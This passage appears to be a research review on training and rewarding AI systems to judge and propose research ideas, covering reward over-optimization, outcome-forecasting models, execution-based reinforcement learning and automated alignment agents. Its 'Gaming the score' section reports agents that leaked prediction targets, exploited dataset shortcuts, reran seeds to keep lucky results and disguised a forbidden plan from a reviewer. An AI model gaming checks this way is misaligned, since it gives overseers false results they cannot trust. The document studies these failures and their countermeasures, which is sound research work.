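Neutral rewriting made no clear difference in TIGER, and it can't remove a bias towards a topic or method. Correcting for length has a similar limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested a length correction on methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The correction didn't relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse, possibly because training shifts to other cues when a developer blocks one.

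**Ensembles of judges** reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it, according to the survey of large reasoning models. In the selection example, suppose that half of the cue's variance is common to all judges and half is specific to each. Replacing one judge with the average of ten raises the winning idea's quality from 1.8 to 2.0, but it also raises the winner's level of the shared bias from 0.9 to 1.0 points. Averaging reduces the judge-specific noise, so selection acts more strongly on both quality and the shared bias. Ensembles are still worthwhile here, but they make the shared bias harder to notice because the judges agree more.

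**Limits on drift** are usually penalties on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues' theory helps explain when the penalty should work. If the judge's errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty keeps improving true quality. If extreme errors are more common, a model can earn an enormous reward by producing a few wildly overrated outputs, with almost no drift and no gain in quality.

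Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that seemed to be the safer kind, although the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A reward with a fixed maximum also rules out the extreme case. Tong and colleagues' tournament has a fixed maximum because no idea can win more than all of its matches. This maximum protects against a single wildly overrated idea but not against a steady preference for fashionable ones. With normal distributions, a drift limit reduces the gains in quality and in the cue by the same proportion, so it reduces the bias only by giving up some of the improvement.

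Fresh ratings of the generator's latest ideas can correct a judge that has drifted from its raters. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. New ratings also take researchers' time, and they can't correct a bias that the researchers still have.

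## Models trained on published experimental results

Papers report many thousands of comparisons between methods on shared benchmarks, and these scores measure how well a method performed rather than anyone's opinion of the idea. A developer can therefore, without running any experiments, use published results to train a model that judges research ideas.

### How a paper becomes a training pair

Wen and colleagues start with papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language, vision and robotics. A language model discards the papers that don't test a method. From the rest it extracts the research goal, the methods compared and their scores, then writes a summary of each method that leaves out the results. Authors often describe competing methods briefly, and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarizes those from the papers that introduced them.

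Both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because scores from different papers may reflect different settings or data. Wen and colleagues label the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one, and drop ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. The most common extraction error is mistaking whether a higher score is better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacking chatbots but bad in one about defending them. Sixteen students checked the 1,585 test pairs against the original papers, and the error rate they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking. The 6,000 training pairs didn't get this check, so they probably contain more errors.

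Mule and colleagues take their 11,488 pairs of methods from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that listed the best scores on each benchmark. Both methods in a pair are scored on the same benchmark, and the researchers remove near-ties by keeping only pairs whose scores differ by about one, two or three standard deviations. The two methods can come from different papers, so these comparisons are less controlled, and one method may rank higher because it used a larger model.

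### Accuracy on later papers

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to pick the winning method in each training pair. Every test pair includes at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't have read about the result. Their system also searches for related papers from before that date. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0%.

The search helped only when the system summarised whole papers. On a sample of 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with full-paper summaries. The abstracts seem to have biased the model towards older ideas.

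Part of the improvement may come from more consistent answers when the order of the two methods is swapped, but consistency alone can't explain a score above about 50%, so 77% is good evidence that the model learned to predict results. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training data, so the pairs probably don't contain a simple clue in their wording that any model could pick up. Perhaps GPT-4.1 already knew a lot about which methods work, and the training taught it to use that knowledge.

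### The comparison with researchers

Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics. Most had published on their assigned topic, and each panel of five judged pairs by majority vote. The panels were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%).

With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 35–63% for the panels and 50–77% for the system. A paired test is more informative because both judged the same pairs, but its result depends on how many pairs only the panels got right. The system's lead of seven pairs is statistically significant at the 5% level only if there was at most one such pair. There would be about eight if the system's mistakes were unrelated to the panels', so the lead is suggestive but could well be due to chance. However, the scoring favoured the researchers, who had to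 answer each pair only once.

Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" for people of 60.0%, or 27 pairs, by taking the best researcher on each topic. They chose these researchers by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that some of the researchers were good at the task.

The researchers did not agree much with each other either. Individual answers matched the panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

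People can also agree strongly and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts who predicted the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. The experts agreed with one another far more than expected by chance, but their majority vote was right on only 24 of 50 tests.

If researchers are this close to chance, a model trained to copy their votes would learn almost nothing useful about which method scores higher. That conclusion applies to quick forecasts, though. A scientist choosing a real project would normally read more and perhaps run a pilot experiment.

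### Tests for shortcuts

A model could predict winners well just by working out which method is newer, because new papers usually report that the new method won. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing pairs where the newer method had won with pairs where the older one had, and their system's accuracy was similar on both sets. The system did have a slight bias towards longer descriptions.

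To test for bias towards famous laboratories, the researchers added names such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the summaries of losing ideas, and accuracy held up. This suggests that names don't sway the judge much, but it doesn't test subtler signs of prestige, such as expensive equipment. Those signs are also less of a problem with outcome labels than with citations, because if methods that use more computing power really do score higher, a judge that favours them is forecasting correctly.

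Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, 289 of which were suitable for testing. On average, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut favored the winning idea and 68.5% where it favored the losing one. One of the larger gaps, 80.6% versus 62.0%, was for ideas tailored to a specific problem. The system relies partly on such features, but it is still right more often than not when they favor the losing idea.

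Recency matters more in Mule and colleagues' data. The newer idea won in 57% of their training pairs and the older one in 18%, and the rest were from the same year. Their test pairs have a similar imbalance. A rule that always picked the newer idea, and chose arbitrarily when the years matched, would score about 67% on the test pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. The descriptions leave out dates, but a model can often guess an idea's age from the techniques involved.

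Mule and colleagues' main model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, scored 77.1%, about 10 points higher than the recency rule. It was right on 84.9% of pairs when the newer idea won and on 69.7% when the older one did. It must have learned a good deal besides recency, because a judge that always picked the newer idea would have been wrong on every pair where the older one won.

### How far the skill transfers

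Mule and colleagues beat GPT-5 with a model small enough to run on one graphics card, but the lead depends on the test set. Their training and test ideas come from the same years and often from the same leaderboards, so the model could learn what tends to do well on a particular benchmark. They also tested their models on newer leaderboards outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, and on a version of Wen and colleagues' test set.

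| Test set | Main fine-tuned model | Best fine-tuned variant | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs from NLP leaderboards | 77.1% | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| 705 pairs from other fields | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues | 63.4% | 67.5% | – |

The lead over GPT-5 nearly disappears in other fields, where a consistent judge could score 49.1% by guessing. The pairs from other fields were probably harder, because Mule and colleagues didn't remove near-ties from them. On the 52 pairs whose papers all date from 2025 or later, one variant got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, but 52 pairs are too few to show a difference.

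The 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs is better evidence of transfer, because a different group built that test by a different method. The variant that scored 67.5% writes out its reasoning before answering. Mule and colleagues compare this score with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 got without fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system is a fairer comparison. It scored 77.0% on a slightly smaller version of the test, though it used a much larger model and could search the literature.

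### Newer forecasters

Models released since then can forecast some results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five of them the code for a small machine-learning task, its current score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the 269 changes, and its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49 with the actual changes. Under a simple normal model, picking the idea with the highest forecast would achieve √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from picking the best idea.

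These changes may have been easier to judge than ordinary research ideas. Bansal and colleagues had models propose the changes and asked them to make half harmful but plausible. By their figures, someone who knew only whether a change was meant to help could have predicted the direction of its effect about 74% of the time. The tasks were also old Kaggle competitions, whose winning techniques are widely known.

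*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such forecasts improve research. At each step, an AI research agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model with no special training for the task chose one to run. The agent's average score on 20 machine-learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 is the best published result. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the model's choices achieved about 40% of the possible gain. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729, or about 70% of the possible gain.

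Success in machine learning doesn't guarantee success in other sciences. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes an early test in which models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered findings. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than comparing two independently written ideas, and note that even a small fine-tuned model scored above 80%. In the social sciences, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate people's answers in 70 survey experiments for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. But a model trained on human writing seems unusually well suited to simulating survey answers.

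Experimental results in physics, chemistry and biology look harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in these fields. Models answered 14–26% correctly and human experts about 20%. The experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. A laboratory needs to know which predictions to trust as much as it needs accurate ones, because it can save money only by skipping experiments whose results it can safely predict. The tested models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may do better.

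### What published comparisons leave out

All of these forecasts concern a research question that someone has already chosen. Wen and colleagues' system can predict which of two jailbreaking methods will succeed more often, but its training labels don't indicate whether jailbreaking is worth studying. It also can't compare a jailbreaking method with a new way of compressing models, because the two share no benchmark. A laboratory could therefore use a model that is excellent at this kind of forecast to plan its research and still spend its budget on trivial questions.

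Even the published results on a single question are a biased sample. Researchers choose which baselines to include and usually put more effort into tuning their own method. Wen and colleagues use the original paper to describe a baseline, which corrects an unfair description, but the experiment itself may still have been unfair to the baseline. Researchers also often don't publish when a new method fails.

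Records that include every attempt show that failure is common. According to *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, only 10–20% of expert-designed A/B tests at Google and Bing improve their main measure. AI proposals often fail too. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-sol proposed changes to conventional language models without access to past results, and about half of the changes made the models worse.

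Suppose that new methods beat their baselines in 80% of published comparisons but in only 20% of the experiments that a laboratory runs. A judge combines this starting rate with whatever it learns from an idea's description:

odds of success = starting odds × strength of the evidence

The judge trained on papers starts from odds of 4 to 1 in favor of success, when the correct odds are 1 to 4, so it overstates every new idea's odds 16-fold. If an idea's description gives no evidence either way, the judge will put the chance of success at 80% instead of 20%.

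This error matters less for ranking. If all thirty of a laboratory's proposals are new, multiplying all their odds by 16 leaves their order unchanged. The judge could still choose the best three, but it couldn't recognize when none was worth running. A worse problem is that some kinds of idea sound promising but nearly always fail, and the judge can't learn to rank them lower if papers never report those failures.

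Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished projects avoids this filter. They took 35 ideas from Si and colleagues' execution study and paired each with its baseline. After they removed ties, the system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47–78%). This is encouraging but weak evidence. A rule that always chose the baseline would do better than the system if baselines won at least 22 of those pairs.

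A more direct remedy is to learn from complete experimental records, including failures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of changes to the training or running of language models. They put past records in a model's prompt and asked the model to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings. When the prompt included only records from other pretraining setups, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

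One case illustrates why a list of changes that worked before isn't enough to predict results. Variants of a training algorithm called Muon had mostly improved other models, so a simple statistical method that looked up similar experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 for a small model called Nanochat. But Nanochat's standard setup already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. A language model given a description of the setup, but no past records, predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

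## Models rewarded for the results of experiments they propose

A developer who tests a model's ideas sees every result, including the failures that papers leave out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the testing and used the results to teach models to propose better ideas. Si had earlier found that AI ideas lost their advantage over human ideas once people carried them out.

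### From an idea to a reward

The system has three parts. The implementer gives a language model the idea and the existing code, and asks for ten versions of the code change. If a change doesn't fit the existing code, the model gets the error and up to two chances to revise. The scheduler takes the first change that fits and finds free chips. A worker then runs the experiment and records the result.

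Si and colleagues set two tasks. In the post-training task, ideas have to improve a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reward is the highest accuracy this model reaches on validation problems within a fixed training time. The starting program reaches 48.0% accuracy.

In the pre-training task, ideas have to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a language model with 124 million parameters. Human competitors try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible (loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better). Si and colleagues instead trained every run for 25 minutes and used 1 ÷ loss as the reward. In both tasks, an idea whose code fails earns zero.

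### Search and reinforcement learning

The first learning method, evolutionary search, puts earlier ideas and their results in the model's prompt without changing the model's weights. In each round, some requests are for variants combining ideas that beat the starting program, and the rest are for something completely different. The share of requests for variants starts at half and grows over ten rounds.

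On post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4%, mainly by dropping GRPO's clipping rule and then tuning the settings. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same task reached 68.8%. The 0.6-point lead is small, given that the model's score was the best of 500 ideas. On pre-training, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time to the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. Search beat independent sampling with the same number of ideas, so the feedback helped. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

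The second method was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which changed the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. Average accuracy on post-training rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average pre-training reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best result in each round showed no clear improvement. The search used much stronger models, so the two methods are hard to compare.

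### Why safe ideas win

The pre-training reward increases much more for avoiding a failed run than for improving on the starting program. The starting program's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from the search, with a loss of 3.141, gives 0.318. That improvement adds only 0.011, while avoiding a failed run adds 0.307, about 27 times as much. Fewer failures could explain the whole rise in the average reward. If every working idea only matched the starting program, increasing the share of ideas that run from 63% to 80% would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

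Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and matches the starting program, while a complex one runs half the time and matches the best result from the search. The simple idea gets an average reward of 0.29 and the complex one 0.16, so GRPO raises the probability of the simple one. The complex idea would need a loss of about 1.7 to get the same average reward, far below anything the search found. A laboratory that could try each idea ten times would prefer the complex one, because it has to work only once.

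The training records fit this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complex, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. At the start of pre-training, 51 of 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one normalization method for another or averaging the model's weights over recent training steps. By the end, 119 of 128 did.

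Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task. Adding earlier ideas to the prompt made no clear difference. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long but didn't raise the reward. A penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas kept the wording varied but didn't markedly improve the results. The team stopped all three attempts early, so this is only weak evidence that the remedies don't work.

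### Varied wording, similar methods

A later project, *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), suggests why penalizing repeated words may not be enough. *REI* trained an idea generator on the history of code changes at the Chinese company Alibaba. It first fine-tuned the generator on changes that had worked, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on both successes and failures. The reward was therefore a prediction based on past results rather than the result of a new experiment.

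During reinforcement learning, measures of diversity in wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures of diversity in methods changed by 18–29%. The range of methods narrowed more when the reward model was more accurate. As the reward model's pairwise accuracy rose from 55% to 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49% to 63%. Noisy rewards are therefore not the only cause of diversity collapse. If one family scores better on average, an accurate reward model will push the generator towards it more consistently.

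Zou and colleagues label each idea with its family and adjust its reward:

*corrected reward* = *R* − *β* · *s* · *φ*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, *φ* is how many standard deviations the family's usual reward is above or below the average family's, and *β* sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers rewards for ideas from successful families and raises them for ideas from weaker ones, but the best idea from each family in the group keeps its original reward. A family may score well because its methods are good, so the correction sacrifices some accuracy to keep the model proposing ideas from other families.

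On a test based on nanoGPT records, the most common family of ideas had a 62% share after ordinary GRPO and a 34% share with the full method. Zou and colleagues also tested ideas on Alibaba's recommendation system. The generator's top idea reduced the loss 69% of the time, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. The generator already reached 68% without the correction, so most of its lead over people came from learning the company's history. With three attempts, the correction raised the success rate from 79% to 83%. Any reduction in loss counted as a success, so these figures don't show whether the very best ideas got better.

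### Rewarding the best result

A more direct remedy is to change what the training maximizes. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model while it works on a single problem, and replace the average reward with

*J* = log E[*e*^(*βR*)]

The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, and a larger *β* moves the objective closer to the maximum. Suppose a safe idea always gets a reward of 1, while a risky one gets 2 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The safe idea's average reward is five times as high. With *β* = 2, the objective is still higher for the safe idea (2.0 versus 1.9), but with *β* = 5 it is higher for the risky one (7.7 versus 5.0). Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust *β* during training, because a high value early on makes training unstable and a low value later makes the model insensitive to small improvements.

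Their system also starts many attempts from earlier solutions. It favours the promising ones but gives a bonus to those it has rarely explored. They tested both parts on a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| What training maximized | Best time when building on earlier solutions (µs) | Best time when starting afresh (µs) |
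|---|---|---|
| Mostly the best results | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| The average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| Nothing (no training) | 2,061 | 5,352 |

The new objective helped a great deal, but only when combined with earlier solutions. Training on the average reward was barely better than no training. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Favouring high rewards can still narrow the search too early, because a direction that scores badly now may lead to better results later. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a curiosity bonus. A small network learns to predict how the main model's internal state will change as it writes. The main model gets a larger bonus when it chooses a less likely word and the prediction is unusually wrong. Averaged over three runs, the bonus improved results on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18%, and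 the generated programs were more varied. Feng and colleagues caution that varied code doesn't prove that the underlying ideas are new.

Another system, *HarnessTTT* (2026), trains a model to propose search procedures for a second model to follow. It was tested on two mathematical problems, with scores scaled so that its preferred training objective scored 1.00 on each. A proposer trained with GRPO instead scored 0.38 and 0.26, and an untrained proposer scored 0.14 and 0.21.

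These methods largely solve the problem of average rewards when a single task has a fast, finely graded score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method doesn't yet work with pass-or-fail rewards or where nobody can verify the result. It is also designed to solve the task at hand rather than to train a model that judges new problems well. None of these projects reran Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment with a new objective, so it remains unclear whether these methods would produce better open-ended research ideas.

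### Agents searching for alignment methods

The same approach can work on AI safety problems where solutions can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and earlier results, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

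The Claude agents searched without any updates to their own weights, since training changed only the small target models. They carried lessons forward in a memory file and shared results on a forum and leaderboard. An agent may therefore have made better choices by the end of a run without becoming a better researcher on the next problem.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined the results using the geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve one of the benchmarks. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

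For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each but couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while there were only about four human ideas for each failure. If individual ideas from both sides were equally good on average, with normally distributed scores, the best of 150 would be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. The experiment is good evidence that rapid testing beats a single untested proposal, but weak evidence that Claude has better taste than the researchers. Chen and colleagues also don't treat it as a direct comparison.

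In another experiment, more relevant to the value of human taste, they started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. A good starting idea may not matter much when an agent can test and replace ideas this quickly.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 designed a training set of only about 2,400 examples, which raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

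The agents' ideas converged even though their weights didn't change. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. They found no relationship between the variety of ideas and performance across the ten failures.

Variety mattered more in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong problem, using data about which chatbot answers people prefer. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied, and the team improved faster and finished with a better score. This is an easy remedy for diversity collapse, though the experiment compared just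 one team of nine in each condition.

The best agent method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Some of the 97% may be overfitting, because the agents could make unlimited submissions and see their scores on the same test questions. Still, Wen and colleagues found that the top method also worked on mathematics and coding data.

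### Gaming the score

A model that learns from measured results can exploit errors in the measurement, just as a model trained on approval can exploit a judge. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, several ideas changed nanoGPT so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. In response, the researchers added a final check that makes nanoGPT predict one token at a time, and they kept the other task's validation code where the implementer couldn't edit it.

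Wen and colleagues had removed the labels and tried to remove shortcuts from their data, but the agents found others. In mathematics, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also resubmitted methods with different random seeds and kept the runs that scored well by chance. A cap on submissions helped only when it was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

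Chen and colleagues had a model check each method's code before training, and kept the hidden test data where the agents couldn't access it. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A second check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true number of cheating attempts could be higher, since the second check may have missed some.

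Even with these safeguards, the score may not measure what matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system improved scores on a standard measure of noise removal in gene-activity data, but a biologist who reviewed the work warned that better scores don't always lead to new biological insights. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks that people can't reliably check. Automated work on such tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors, even if no agent is trying to cheat.

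### Results against people

AI systems have beaten the best available human result on some tasks but not others.

| Task | How the AI learned | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy (Si and colleagues) | Search | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT training time (Si and colleagues) | Search | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Kernel for an H100 chip, official timing (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Weights trained | 1,161 µs | 1,371 µs |
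| Kernel for an AMD chip, first test machine (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Weights trained | 1,669 µs | 1,654 µs |
| Upper bound in a number-theory problem posed by Erdős, lower is better (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Weights trained | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
| Weak-to-strong gap recovered (Wen and colleagues) | Search | 97% | 23% |

The human results took very different amounts of effort. Two people produced the 23% result in a week, while the 2.1-minute record built on successive improvements by many competitors. The difference on the AMD kernel is too small to be statistically significant.

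A related nanoGPT contest allows changes only to the optimizer and training settings, and counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 set a record of 2,930 steps in May 2026, ahead of the human baseline of 2,990. That took two agents about 10,000 training runs. By August, the human record was 2,600. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models without internet access started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726.

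None of the 153 attempts in the August test produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and their results differed largely because of how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or because their own code had crashed, while stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the method had changed. Claude Opus 5 got one of its best results by retuning a setting it had already tried.

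## The noise, cost and scale of experimental rewards

Two runs of the same method often give different results because training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Experimental results are therefore noisy labels too. Repetition can reduce this noise, so it makes sense to repeat borderline experiments, as the stronger models did in Prime Intellect's test.

### How many runs a comparison takes

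Suppose that two methods' scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, and that their true averages differ by *Δ*. With *n* runs of each method, the difference between the observed averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A common standard in statistics is 80% power, which means detecting a real difference 80% of the time while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, *Δ* must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

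*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × *σ*²/*Δ*² ≈ 16*σ*²/*Δ*²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs per method, and halving the difference quadruples that number. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to training runs with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points then takes 16, 44 and 99 runs per method.

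Picking the better of two methods is easier than proving that they differ. If the gap is half a standard deviation, the method with the higher average is truly better 64% of the time after one run of each, 81% after six and 95% after 22.

Noise varies greatly between setups. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, and *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model to use tools to answer questions about images. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text.

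| Training setup | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs per method to detect a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 32 billion parameters (*Correctness vs Efficiency*) | Up to 0.5 | Up to 4 |
| Code, 7 billion parameters (*Correctness vs Efficiency*) | 0.7–1.0 | 8–16 |
| Images and tools, 7 billion parameters (*PRIOR*) | 0.19 and 1.08 | 1–19 |
| Training from scratch, 1 billion parameters, noisiest cases (Magnusson and colleagues) | Up to 2 | Up to 63 |
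| Reinforcement learning (Verma) | 5 | About 390 |

Most of these standard deviations come from only three runs, so the true value could easily be half as large or several times larger. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculated from six runs that between 1 and 94 are needed, depending on the measure, and warned that these figures were accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Some of the noise comes from the test rather than the training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the same model's accuracy could vary by up to 15% between attempts at a 30-question mathematics test. A longer test reduces this noise without retraining. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error of its benchmark, so a longer test would have reduced only the smaller source of noise.

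It also takes many runs to show that an idea made no difference. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, studied two methods whose scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the methods were identical, it would take about 12 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that they differed by less than 0.01. With two runs of each, the chance would be about 3%. A developer who labels an idea a failure after one or two disappointing runs may therefore teach the model to avoid a good one.

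Researchers rarely repeat large experiments this often. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs are uncommon at its scale and cites comparisons that used a single run per method on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A judge trained on published results learns from these single-run comparisons.

Automated systems can rerun only the experiments with doubtful results. The research agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) accept a new method outright if it beats the current best by more than two standard deviations, and rerun it once if the gain is smaller. This requires few reruns but is lenient. If the current best method's score comes from one ordinary run, an equally good method will beat that score twice in a row a third of the time, because each of the three runs is equally likely to be the worst.

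### One idea, many programs

An idea's measured result can depend on who programs it, and rerunning one program doesn't show how much. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had AI agents write up to a dozen new programs for each of several ideas about classifying tabular data. Among programs that faithfully followed the same idea, accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. Yet 69–83% of the programs got exactly the same score with all three random seeds, so rerunning them would have missed most of the uncertainty.

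Choosing the best program also made its idea look better than it was. In two coding setups, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points, while fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this gap, which was about 0.03 points on the median task. Still, a developer who wants to reward the idea should usually add another implementation before rerunning the old one. Ning and colleagues estimate that a second run per program is worthwhile only when writing a program costs about 10 to 13 times as much as running it.

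### The price of a label

Wen and colleagues paid researchers $50 to forecast the winners of 6 to 12 pairs of methods, or about $4–8 for each nine-minute forecast. In Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, each batch of post-training ideas needed 256 GPUs at once, and each batch of 128 pre-training ideas needed 1,024 GPUs, eight per idea, for 25 minutes.

At the high end, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used up to 16,000 GPU-hours to test a single change to a training method. The table shows totals calculated by multiplying these figures. The comparison is approximate because the chips differ.

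| Evidence | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One researcher's forecast | 0 |
| One pre-training idea, run once (Si and colleagues) | 3.3 |
| Two such ideas, 63 runs each | 420 |
| One batch of 128 such ideas | 427 |
| All 68 batches | 29,000 |
| One test of a change at larger scale (Khatri and colleagues) | Up to 16,000 |
| Two such changes, 63 runs each | Up to 2 million |

At $2 per GPU-hour, testing one small idea once costs about $7, roughly the same as one expert's forecast. Experiments become expensive when developers need to repeat them or use larger models. Two million GPU-hours is about five times what Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study.

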